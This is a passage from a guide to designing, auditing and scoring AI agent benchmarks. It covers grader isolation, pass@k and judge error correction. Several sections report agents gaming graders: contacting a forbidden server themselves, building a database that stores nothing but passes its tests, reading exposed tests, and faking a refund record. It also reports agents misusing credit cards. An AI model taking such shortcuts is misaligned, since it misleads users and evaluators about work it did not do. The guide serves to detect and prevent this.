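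The guide also recommends reading transcripts before trusting a score, and one of its results shows why. Each model attempted each task three times, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, failed 13 of its 24 runs. Eleven of those failures left no result file, and only two contained a bad fit. When the model did deliver a file, it was right 11 times out of 13, so the failure count alone makes it look worse at fitting peaks than it was. A lab that knew this might fix the way the agent saves its work instead of looking for a model that knows more physics. Eight synthetic spectra are too few for a firm conclusion about any model, but they were enough to find both of these problems.

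### Running agents in small batches

Once the grader gives the right verdicts on the prepared submissions, the author can try real agents on the task. Bercovich suggests running them in batches of five and looking for what the failures have in common. Five runs are too few to measure a success rate. An agent that can do the task 30% of the time will fail all five about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), so five failures don't prove that it can't do the task. But five transcripts are often enough to reveal a repeated problem, and an author can read all of them.

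Some failures have little to do with the skill under test. PyTorchKR mentions an audit of Terminal-Bench in which switching OpenAI's models from one agent harness to another lowered their accuracy by up to 29.9 percentage points. The gap shrank when the agents had more time, and the auditors attributed it more to the time limit than to ability. A task author should check whether failed runs ended with a wrong answer or ran out of time.

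Successful runs need reading too. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025) reports on 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. The researchers used language models to search the transcripts and found behaviour that nobody had reported before. Some agents had looked for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task, and others had misused credit cards while booking flights.

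A result that doesn't fit a task's difficulty is a good reason to read the transcripts. Zhu and colleagues point out that consistent failure on easy tasks may mean that the tasks are impossible, while success on only the difficult ones may mean that there is a shortcut. They found a fault this way in CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on websites. One kind of attack requires the agent to make a website contact a forbidden server. Agents succeeded at this attack in every round of mock tests, which seemed suspicious. The grader checked only whether anything had contacted the server, so agents could pass by contacting it themselves without attacking the website. Success rates fell by 10% after the researchers removed this shortcut.

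Zhu and colleagues also repaired the check that searched a log for the word SLEEP. They report that applying the Agentic Benchmark Checklist cut CVE-Bench's overestimate of agents' performance by 33% in absolute terms, a result that cybersecurity experts confirmed. This shows that two ordinary-looking checks can account for a large part of a score, but not how much another team would gain from the checklist, since Zhu and colleagues wrote it and made the repairs themselves.

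### Telling a hard task from a broken one

If every agent fails a task, the task may be a valuable test of abilities that agents don't yet have, or it may be impossible for anyone. The score is zero in both cases, so the author needs other evidence to tell them apart.

Bercovich first suggests comparing the failures with the difficulty the author expected. Suppose an author says the hard part of a task is reconstructing a damaged database, but every run fails while the agent is trying to install a program. The task is then hard for the wrong reason, and the author has to change the instruction, the environment or the claim about what the task measures. This comparison is much more convincing if the author wrote down the expected difficulty before seeing any runs.

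A second warning sign is that several agents arrive at the same "wrong" answer. There are usually many ways to make a mistake, so agreement suggests that the agents' answer may be a sensible reading of the instruction or that the reference is wrong. In the invented flight task, four agents out of five might book the $385 fare with the $25 fee and fail because the total comes to $410. The likely cause would be the wording of the price limit. Models with similar training can also share a misconception, so agreement isn't proof, and Bercovich accepts that it is sometimes harmless. The task author should have somebody work out the answer again without looking at the reference.

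The author can also tell an agent how to solve the task and see whether it passes. This guidance doesn't belong in the final instruction. If the guided agent passes, the difficulty lay in finding the method, and the grader accepts at least one answer produced by that method. If the agent still fails, Bercovich would look harder at the grader. The method may also be difficult to carry out even for someone who knows it, so the author needs to read these transcripts as well. The test described earlier, adding a disputed fact to the instruction, shows only whether the difficulty depended on that fact.

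If installing one extra library or changing a program's version makes the success rate jump, the task probably depends on something its author didn't mean to test.

### What 125 unsolved tasks turned out to be

*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, September 2026) shows how often a score of zero has an explanation other than difficulty. The study examined the records of people building the third version of Terminal-Bench, which cover 639 scored tasks and 28,801 runs that cost the builders about $106,000. Of these runs, 21,219 were ordinary attempts by agents, 1,605 were runs of reference solutions, 1,309 were empty submissions, and 4,668 were runs in which the builders told an agent to pass by any available route.

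No agent had honestly passed 125 of the tasks. The researchers put each of these tasks through a series of checks and stopped at the first one that settled the matter:

| Finding | Tasks | What to do with the task |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution fails | 14 | Repair the solution, the grader or the environment |
| At least half of the agents' failures come from the infrastructure | 8 | Fix the infrastructure before drawing conclusions |
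| An agent can pass only by getting round the grader | 4 | Redesign or remove it |
| Every recorded run of the reference solution passes | 78 | Keep it as a candidate for genuine difficulty |
| There is too little evidence that anyone can do it | 21 | Leave it undecided |

Two tasks illustrate the difference, though a leaderboard would show 0% for both. In iron-codex, agents failed all 33 runs although the reference solution passed, and the median failed attempt used about 275,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models write). In pipeline-tied-weights, an infrastructure failure ended all 18 attempts before the agent had done any substantial work.

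So about 62% of the unsolved tasks remained, but the researchers don't call them proven hard. For 53 of the 78, the builders had run the reference solution only once. Requiring at least two runs would leave 25 tasks. A passing reference solution also doesn't show that the grader would accept a different correct one, or that the agents failed at the part meant to be hard. The researchers checked separately whether agents had failed at that part, and left cases undecided where the transcripts were inconclusive. Bercovich, one of the paper's authors, contributes to the benchmark, so this isn't a fully independent audit.

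The study also covers 555 proposals that were left out of the benchmark. Agents passed an average of 17% of runs on tasks that reviewers rejected as ambiguous, and 18% on those with a broken or unpredictable setup. Many difficult tasks with no faults have similar rates, so an author can't identify a fault from a low success rate. A moderate rate doesn't show that a task is free of faults either, since tasks with graders that agents could exploit averaged 41%. These averages are approximate because a language model sorted the rejections by reading the reviewers' discussions, and it gave each task only one main reason.

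For tasks that somebody has solved, Lue Chee Lip and colleagues suggest looking at how many tokens the shortest honest success took. The median was 24,829 for tasks that agents rarely passed and 12,388 for those they passed more often. If you picked one task at random from each group, the rarely passed one would have the higher count 75% of the time. Token count is therefore a useful clue to difficulty, but some models write more than others to do the same work.

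The researchers have proposed, but not yet run, a stricter version of the experiment with hints. The tester keeps the model, tools and time limit fixed and adds a little more information at each stage. A task that becomes easy after one small hint may have lacked context, while one that needs a lot of guidance is more likely to be genuinely hard.

### When agents exploit the grader

Agents can think of shortcuts, just as a task's author can. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) uses the common term "reward hacking" for satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent, and considers it a growing problem as agents become more capable.

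*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells a case that the computer scientist Ion Stoica described at a conference in 2026. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster and passed all the tests, but the database no longer stored any data. The test data followed a regular pattern, so the agent's program could calculate each value the tests required.

According to Lorica, the requirements never stated that the database had to store whatever its users supplied, and the test data were more predictable than real data. The missing requirement seems minor, because any competent reader would expect a database to store data. The tests were the bigger problem, and they should have saved unpredictable values and then read them back.

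Other exploits target the grader itself. Zhu and colleagues showed that SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, left its tests within the agent's reach, so an agent could score 100% without completing a single job. They didn't claim that any published score depended on this weakness, but a perfect score from such a benchmark would be no evidence of programming ability.

The chance that a trial run reveals a loophole depends heavily on the model. Suppose one model cheats in 60% of its runs on a new task and another in only 1%. Five trial runs would include at least one case of cheating about 99% of the time with the first model (1 − 0.4⁵), but only about 5% of the time with the second (1 − 0.99⁵). An author who tries a task on only one well-behaved model may therefore miss a loophole that another model would use in most of its runs.

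Terminal-Bench deals with this by telling some agents to pass by any available route. When Lue Chee Lip and colleagues went through the results, they counted a bypass only if the agent had left behind something that defeated the check when the grader ran; suspicious behaviour or access to the grader's files wasn't enough. Efroni instead plants known loopholes in tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, because people and model judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheating. That is a good way to compare how often models cheat, but it doesn't show whether a task has loopholes that nobody planted.

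The author should isolate the grader so that the agent can't read or change the tests, the answers or the program that compares them. Isolation wouldn't have prevented the database trick, which needed only predictable data, so the author should still test the isolated grader with the shortcut submission. Bercovich warns that a repair that blocks cheating can also make the task impossible, so after each repair the author should resubmit all five pieces of work, including those that got the right verdict before. If the weakness is in the harness, every task built on it may need the same repair.

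### Automatic audits and expert reviewers

AI models can do some of this checking. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues released Auto Benchmark Audit, in which one AI agent collects a task's files and another, the auditor, looks for faults in the instruction, the environment and the grader. For each fault, the auditor must cite the file that shows it, rate how serious it is and suggest a repair. The auditor can work from the task's files alone, but it finds more faults when it also reads transcripts of earlier runs.

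The researchers first had it read the files of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major faults, which make a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 14.1% for coding, 20.6% for agents and tool use, and 42.2% for safety and alignment, where graders often have to judge complicated answers.

To test how reliable such reports are, the researchers compared some of them with repairs that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers had proposed independently. Those repairs addressed 21 separate faults. With access to transcripts, the auditor identified 14 of them exactly (66.7%) and another three in part. Of its 24 reports, 58.3% matched one of these faults exactly and 70.8% matched at least partly. Some of the others may also have been correct, because the maintainers hadn't looked for every fault. The researchers checked 11 further reports by hand and judged eight correct and one partly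 correct.

The auditor found 62.5% of the known faults in one scientific benchmark and 83.3% in another, but only 50.0% and 40.7% of its reports, respectively, were exact matches. It also flagged both tasks that OpenAI used as examples of unreliable grading in SWE-bench Verified, without searching the web or reading the projects' histories.

An auditor with this record can help decide which tasks a person should check first, but it is too unreliable to approve or reject them, because it misses too many problems and reports too many doubtful ones. The 25.7% is therefore better read as the share of tasks that are suspect than the share that are broken. Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. This could be because the flagged tasks were broken, or because the auditor tended to flag tasks that were merely hard.

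Terminal-Bench therefore still needs human reviewers, and Bercovich thinks they should be able to solve the task themselves. An earlier version used randomly assigned reviewers who had made tasks of their own. They were good at tidying up other people's tasks, but that doesn't help if the idea behind a task is bad. Reviewers from outside the field can also mistake technical language for difficulty.

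Bercovich wants reviewers who have built a task themselves as well as knowing the field. He finds that experts are great at spotting problems but can rarely certify that a task is correct, because they aren't used to thinking about all the ways an agent might reach the answer or cheat. Ideally, the same reviewer would work with the author from the first idea until the benchmark accepts the task. Some tasks have taken the two of them well over forty hours. He also values AI reviews, but not when the author uses AI to answer them, because the task gets steadily more artificial as the two models respond to each other. If serious problems keep turning up after two or three rounds of review, it may be better to start again with another task.

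Few benchmarks with thousands of tasks could do this. Bercovich argues that most would be better with fewer tasks. A builder who needs a large number can use an automatic audit to flag tasks for experts to review, and have the experts also check a random sample of the unflagged tasks to estimate how much the audit missed.

### Trial submissions for the refund task

In the invented refund task, the manager now has an instruction, eight checks on the shop's data and four criteria for the email. Suppose that the shop's software lets support staff correct payment records by hand, which gives the manager an idea for a shortcut. The five submissions are:

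| Submission | What it does | Correct verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Looks up the order and the refund policy, refunds charge A, then emails an apology that promises $48 within five working days | Pass | It meets every check and criterion |
| Do-nothing agent | Stops immediately | Fail | There is no refund and no email |
| Different valid solution | Emails the apology first, giving the correct calendar date, then refunds charge B | Pass | The instruction leaves the order, the choice of charge and the wording open |
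| Near miss | Refunds charge A and emails an apology for the right amount, but promises the money within ten working days | Fail | The refund policy promises five |
| Shortcut | Types a refund into the shop's records without sending any money, then sends a perfect email | Fail | The payment system has not accepted a refund |

Suppose the first four verdicts are right but the shortcut passes. The manager finds that the grader reads the word "accepted" from the shop's records, where the agent can type it. She changes the fifth check to read the payment system's records, which the agent can't edit.

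When the manager runs all five submissions again, the shortcut fails, but so does the reference solution. The payment system takes a minute to confirm a refund, and the grader checks for the confirmation too soon. She changes the grader to wait for it, then runs the five submissions a third time before letting a real agent try the task.

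## Turning verdicts into a score and reporting it

Once a task has passed its trials, testers can run agents on it and collect the verdicts. A leaderboard reduces hundreds of these verdicts to one score per agent. Two testers with identical runs can publish different scores if they disagree about how much credit an almost finished job should get or whether a crashed run counts as a failure.

### Credit for unfinished work

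ShellBench, the benchmark with the restaurant task, gives no partial credit. A run passes only if it meets every correctness criterion and every safety criterion. In the December 2026 results from Koc and colleagues, 42.9% of 84,600 runs passed. Agents met all the correctness criteria in 48.3% of runs, but in 11.2% of those runs they broke a safety criterion, for example by recommending a duplicate payment. Ignoring safety would raise the average pass rate by about five points, and it would help some models much more than others. Qwen 3.8 Flash broke a safety criterion in 22.9% of its fully correct runs, compared with 4.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

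The usual alternative is partial credit, which awards points for each condition the agent meets. Suppose the invented flight task has five conditions: one seat, from Boston to Denver, on Friday, for less than $400, with no other changes to the customer's account. If each condition is worth 20%, an agent that always books a $900 seat but meets the other four conditions scores 80%, even though the customer would not accept any of its bookings.

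Choosing between average score and pass rate can change a ranking considerably. On *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday digital work, GPT-6 Sol in the Qwen Code harness ranked seventeenth of 19 agents by average score but eighth by pass rate. It presumably finished some jobs well and did badly on the rest. A run passes on EverydayBench if it scores at least 85% overall and meets a minimum on every part of the rubric. Moving the cutoff anywhere between 75% and 90% barely changed the ranking. At 95%, only 7.4% of runs passed, and the ranking became less stable. Any author who sets a cutoff should also check how much the ranking changes when the cutoff moves.

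Under an all-or-nothing rule, a judge's small errors add up. If a model judge wrongly rejects 2% of the criteria that an agent has met, and its errors are independent, perfect work with eight criteria will fail about 15% of the time (1 − 0.98⁸). ShellBench's judge agreed with people on 89.9% of 278 sampled criteria, but nobody checked its verdicts on whole runs. One minor criterion can also decide most of the verdicts, as it did in the restaurant task. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of senior engineering work, reduces this problem by letting only the most important criteria block a pass. It counts a partly met one as a miss, because one unsupported claim in a colleague's report makes a reader doubt the rest.

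Partial credit makes sense when the parts are useful by themselves. Someone who needs 50 letters translated is better off with 40 than with none. Partial credit also helps developers find where an agent went wrong, as the process scores described earlier do. For a job that is useful only when finished, a report should give the pass rate first, with the partial score beside it.

### When a pass hides a large difference

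Some tasks have no natural finishing point. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query, passes it if the time is below a threshold, and discards the time. An agent that barely beats the threshold gets the same verdict as one whose query runs ten times faster.

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored published runs from eight benchmarks to see how much information is lost in such verdicts. (Dong also led the audit of failed computer-use runs described earlier.) Their clearest case is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests to find the best solution to an optimisation problem. If a run passes when it beats the median human contestant, the ten best models are statistically tied, and five of them pass 39 of the 40 problems. If the contest scores are used instead, the same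 runs fall into three distinct groups.

A harder threshold would not solve this, because a threshold distinguishes only between agents whose work is close to it. When the researchers required runs to match the contest winner, the ten best newer models separated into two groups, but 89% of the older models scored zero on every problem.

They propose a score that keeps the measured quantity. Let J be the agent's result, such as a running time, J_base a starting point and J_ref a strong reference result. G is 1 if the work passes the checks for correctness and 0 if it doesn't. The score for a run is

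score = G × min(3, max(0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)))

In an invented example, a query initially takes 100 seconds and an expert has reduced this to 25. The table compares four ways to score correct queries. The linear score is the gain in speed divided by the expert's gain.

| Agent's query | Pass/fail at 25 seconds | Log-ratio capped at 1 | Linear in speed | Log-ratio clipped at 3 |
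|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 seconds | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 25 seconds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6.25 seconds | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 second | 1 | 1 | 33 | 3 |

The logarithm follows from two requirements. Changing the unit from seconds to minutes shouldn't affect the score, so the score must be a function f of only the ratio x = J / J_base. And if an agent makes one improvement after another, the total credit should be the sum of the credit for each, so f(xy) = f(x) + f(y). The only continuous functions that satisfy this have the form f(x) = k log x. Dividing by log(J_ref / J_base) sets k so that the reference scores 1.

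The limit of 3 is a convention that prevents one task from dominating the average. In SWE-fficiency, a benchmark about making software faster, the expert sped up one program by a factor of only 1.001. Without the limit, that task would account for a third of the total score.

Other kinds of graded score can mislead. Capping credit at the reference makes ALE-Bench's ten best models tie again, because the differences between them lie above the reference. With a linear score, a few tasks with very large gains determine the result. On ALE-Bench, the top 5% of tasks contributed 79% of the total. SWE-fficiency's official score is a harmonic mean, which gives very low values a large influence, so failed tasks dominate it. The score could not separate any of seven models, although pass/fail verdicts put them in four groups.

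Dong and colleagues also tried their approach on 13 Terminal-Bench tasks, changing each test only to make it print the quantity it measured. They ran four models three times on each task. Claude Opus 5 and two other models had the same number of passes. On a task to speed up a financial calculation, all three models passed every run, but Claude's median speedup was 10.9 times and the others' was 1.3. A difference that large is hard to dismiss, though three runs per task are too few for a firm overall ranking.

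The method suits only some benchmarks. On MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions, pass/fail verdicts separated the leading models better than the graded score did. Only 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks compare a quantity with a threshold, and the researchers found no such tasks in small samples from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and τ²-bench. Once a refund or booking is correct, usually only the cost is left to measure. The researchers report cost separately because a combined score can rank agents by price.

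### Repeated runs

Suppose an agent passes a task 80% of the time and its runs are independent. In four runs, it has a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.2⁴) of passing at least once and a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of passing every time.

Researchers call the first figure pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of runs. Pass@k shows whether the agent can do the task at all. It suits a programmer who can run several attempts and keep the one that works, or a test for dangerous abilities, since an attacker may need to succeed only once. Pass^k shows whether the agent can be relied on every time, which matters to a shop that lets an agent handle refunds unsupervised. The plain 80% is the best estimate of the share of the next thousand jobs that will succeed.

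For a whole benchmark, testers can't use the average pass rate to calculate the share of tasks an agent passes in every run or in at least one. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its ShellBench runs. If it had had the same 62.5% chance on every task, it would have passed all three runs on 24% of tasks and at least one run on 95%. The actual figures were 48.8% and 75.1%, because the model passed some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

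The tester therefore has to count successes on each task separately. If an agent passes c of its n runs on a task, the usual estimates are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With six passes in eight runs, there are 70 ways to choose four runs, and 15 of them contain only passes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. The tester then averages over the tasks. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, points out that reading this as a forecast for new runs requires them to be independent and the setup to stay the same.

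Two agents with the same pass rate can differ greatly in reliability. On *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 both passed 29% of single runs, but GLM-5.2 passed all eight runs on 16% of the tasks and Kimi K3 on none. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi K3 had the highest rate of passing at least once (93.9%) but passed all 20 runs on only 17.6% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 was the most reliable, passing every run on 47.5% of them. The rate of passing at least once is therefore a poor basis for choosing an agent that will run unsupervised.

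Even the ordinary pass rate needs repeated runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used for each task. Setting the models' temperature to zero, which is supposed to make their output less random, didn't remove the variation. An improvement of two or three points based on one run per task may therefore be luck.

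### What grader errors do to a score

Repeating runs reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct a grader's systematic mistakes. Let p be the agent's true success rate, f the share of good work that the grader wrongly fails, and g the share of bad work that it wrongly passes. The passes then come from two groups of runs:

- Good work makes up p of the runs, and the grader passes 1 − f of it.
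- Bad work makes up 1 − p of the runs, and the grader passes g of it.

observed rate = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g

With p = 0.60, f = 0.15 and g = 0.10, the observed rate is 0.51 + 0.04 = 0.55, so an agent that succeeds 60% of the time scores 55%.

Rearranging the formula shows what happens to comparisons:

observed rate = g + p(1 − f − g)

Here 1 − f − g is 0.75, so every true gap between agents shrinks by a quarter. If a second agent's true rate is 70%, its observed rate is 62.5%, and a 10-point lead appears as 7.5 points. Testers need more runs to detect the smaller gap.

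The two kinds of error cancel out when an agent's true success rate p equals g / (f + g), which is 0.40 in this example. The same grader therefore overstates the success rate of agents below 40% and understates it for agents above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds for any imperfect model judge, with a crossing point that depends on the judge's error rates.

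They recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which solves the formula for p:

p = (observed rate − g) / (1 − f − g)

In the example, (0.55 − 0.10) / 0.75 gives 0.60 again. To use this correction, the tester needs estimates of f and g, which come from having people grade some of the same work. Those estimates are uncertain, and dividing by 0.75 magnifies the uncertainty. Suppose people grade 100 good and 100 bad pieces of work and find exactly these error rates. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the corrected score would still have a margin of error of about six points either way, however many more runs the judge grades.

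The correction can fail badly when the grader's error rates differ between agents. Suppose a second agent succeeds only 55% of the time but writes in a style that the judge is more likely to pass, so its false-fail rate is 5% instead of 15%. Its observed rate is 0.55 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.10, or about 57%, which puts it ahead of the better agent's 55%. Correcting both scores with the first agent's error rates widens this gap, giving 62% for the second agent and 60% for the first.

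Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real reversal of this kind when model judges graded two small models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, 1 − f − g was 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. Using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. These were exam questions, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents, but the reversal is another reason to have people grade a sample from each agent.

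There is evidence of such differences on SWE-bench Verified. Dong and colleagues rechecked agents' passes with an earlier study's strengthened tests, which rejected 10.8% to 23.2% of them, depending on the agent. This is the share of passes that are false, which is different from g. (In the example above, it would be 0.04 / 0.55, or 7%.) After the correction, the number of agents statistically tied for first place fell from 23 to five.

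The correction also reversed the order of 8 of the 18 pairs of neighbouring agents with different scores. Removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the original order of these neighbours meant little, and the reversals don't prove that the old tests had ranked them wrongly. Dong and colleagues therefore suggest publishing groups of agents that the benchmark can't distinguish, instead of giving each agent its own rank.

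### Faults in the scoring machinery

Benchmarks differ in how they handle runs that never get a verdict because a server crashes or the agent runs out of time. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), which tests work on spreadsheets, leaves out runs that end in an error or a time-out. *sudo L7* repeats them. *AGIBenchmark* counts running out of time or money as a failure. It repeats crashed runs, and if one still can't be scored, it reports the result both as if the run had failed and as if it had passed.

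The rule for scoring time-outs can change an agent's score by more than the difference between two agents. If an agent passes 60 of 100 runs, fails 20 and times out on 20, its score is 60% if time-outs count as failures and 75% if the tester drops them. Time-outs should count as failures, as they do in AGIBenchmark, because a user who gets nothing before the deadline has no finished job. A broken server is a different case because it is little evidence about the agent.

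A missing verdict is much harder to notice if the software records it as a failure. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) describes such a case on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). HAL had run nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks in two harnesses, one written for that benchmark and one general-purpose (Generalist). On the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database, the Generalist runs scored 13 points lower. A reader could easily conclude from this gap that general-purpose agents are worse at customer service.

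τ-bench grades a run only when the conversation formally ends. The agent can end it by handing the customer to a person, or the simulated customer can end it by replying with a stop signal. The Generalist harness often sent a closing message and exited before either happened, so the grader never ran and HAL recorded a score of zero. Only 51% of the Generalist runs reached the grader, compared with 98% in the other harness.

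Liu replayed the recorded actions and applied the benchmark's rule to the ungraded runs. The Generalist success rate rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap disappeared. Most of the gain came from tasks that require no change to the database. τ-bench also passes an agent that does nothing on these tasks, but this fault had already helped the other harness. On tasks that did require a change, the Generalist rate rose from 28% to 33%, and HAL had stored 23 completed jobs as failures.

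The audit found other faults in HAL and in τ²-bench:

- HAL's software counted some model calls twice, so the reported cost was exactly double in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One run listed at $149.98 had really cost $74.99.
- In 68% of 2,334 airline records, the list of the agent's actions also contained actions by the grader, which had carried out the reference solution in the same environment.
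- An announced correction to τ²-bench's banking grader moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth.
- When Liu re-graded four older τ²-bench files with newer software, their scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The software had not recognised the type of agent and had rebuilt the environment without some of the necessary tools.

None of these faults stopped the software or produced an impossible number. HAL's maintainers confirmed the three faults on their leaderboard within five weeks and added warnings, but the archived numbers remain unchanged. The audit covered only two leaderboards, so it doesn't establish how common such faults are. Both are carefully maintained, and Liu could find the faults only because their records are public.

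The computers that run the test can also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment with one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic first stopped any run that exceeded this amount even briefly, then gradually relaxed the limit. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest limit.

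Giving agents up to about three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate changed no more than chance could explain, because most of the agents that had crashed were going to fail anyway. Above that point, the success rate rose by almost four percentage points while infrastructure errors fell by only another 1.6, so fewer crashes can't account for the whole rise. Agents could also now use methods that needed more memory. In one statistics task, for example, some models start by installing a large set of standard tools, which exhausts the memory under a tight limit, while others write the necessary mathematics themselves.

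Both settings are valid, but they test different things. Anthropic recommends stating both the resources each run is guaranteed and the higher limit at which the system stops it. The effect of extra resources on scores depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench, giving agents five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below three points unless the setups are documented and match.

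### What to publish

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) began with two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores differed by about ten points for what was supposedly the same model. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell which score to cite. The reports had used different harnesses, and the official harness had changed in the meantime.

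They then scored twelve well-known benchmark papers on how fully they described the benchmark, the harness, the model's settings, the cost and the types of failure. Full disclosure in every category would give a score of 1. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older kinds of test averaged 0.66. None of the eight reported what it had cost to run the models, and none identified the exact software environment in a way that later changes couldn't affect. Leaving out the harness category, because the older tests have no harness to describe, would lower the agent papers' average to about 0.36, so that category doesn't explain the gap.

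This was a small pilot, and one person scored each paper once, so the averages are rough. A low score means only that a reader can't tell what the researchers ran, not that the experiment was bad. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest having the test software record what was run, including the version of the grader, in a short file after every run.

The choice of grader matters because reasonable graders disagree. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) applied four automatic graders to the same 2,160 runs of τ²-bench. The model judge agreed with the benchmark's own grader only 56.2% of the time. A pass on τ²-bench therefore means little unless the report names the grader.

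Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues for the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would accompany the score and report what reviewers found, which unstated requirements the tests enforce, how the developers checked for leaked answers, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the trail would also include a second score for that part. Ganhotra would also apply the rule to companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't check but whose scores appear in product announcements beside those from public benchmarks.

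The second score can change which agent ranks first. Suppose a benchmark has 70 sound tasks and 30 broken ones, in line with OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. Agent A passes 55 of the sound tasks and 5 of the broken ones, for a total of 60%. Agent B passes 50 and 12, for a total of 62%. On the sound tasks alone, A leads 79% to 71%. Readers can make this comparison only if the auditors publish a verdict for each task, which Ganhotra notes OpenAI did not do. The auditors should also identify broken tasks by examining the tasks themselves, because removing the tasks that agents failed would raise the scores even if those tasks were sound.

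A complete report doesn't have to be long. This invented one covers 100 tasks with four runs each, and uses the error rates from the earlier example:

| Item | What the tester publishes |
|---|---|
| Success rate | 55% of 400 runs, ± 8 points |
| Repeated runs | Passed all four on 38% of tasks, and at least one on 71% |
| Share graded | 396 of 400 runs; four crashed twice and count as failures, and the rate would be 56% if all four had passed |
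| Known broken tasks | 12, listed by name with the fault in each |
| Score on the other 88 tasks | 59% |
| Grader | Name, version and date, with the model and prompt for any model judge |
| Grader errors | 15% false fails and 10% false passes, from 200 runs of this agent graded by people |
| Success rate corrected for grader errors | 60%, ± 13 points |
| Setup | Versions of the model, harness and environment, time limit, guaranteed memory and maximum memory |
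| Cost | Average dollars and tokens per run, with the date of the prices |

The corrected rate has the wider margin of error because it includes the uncertainty about the grader. If the tester later fixes the grader, they should re-grade the saved runs, check a few of the changed verdicts by hand, and publish the old and new scores side by side.
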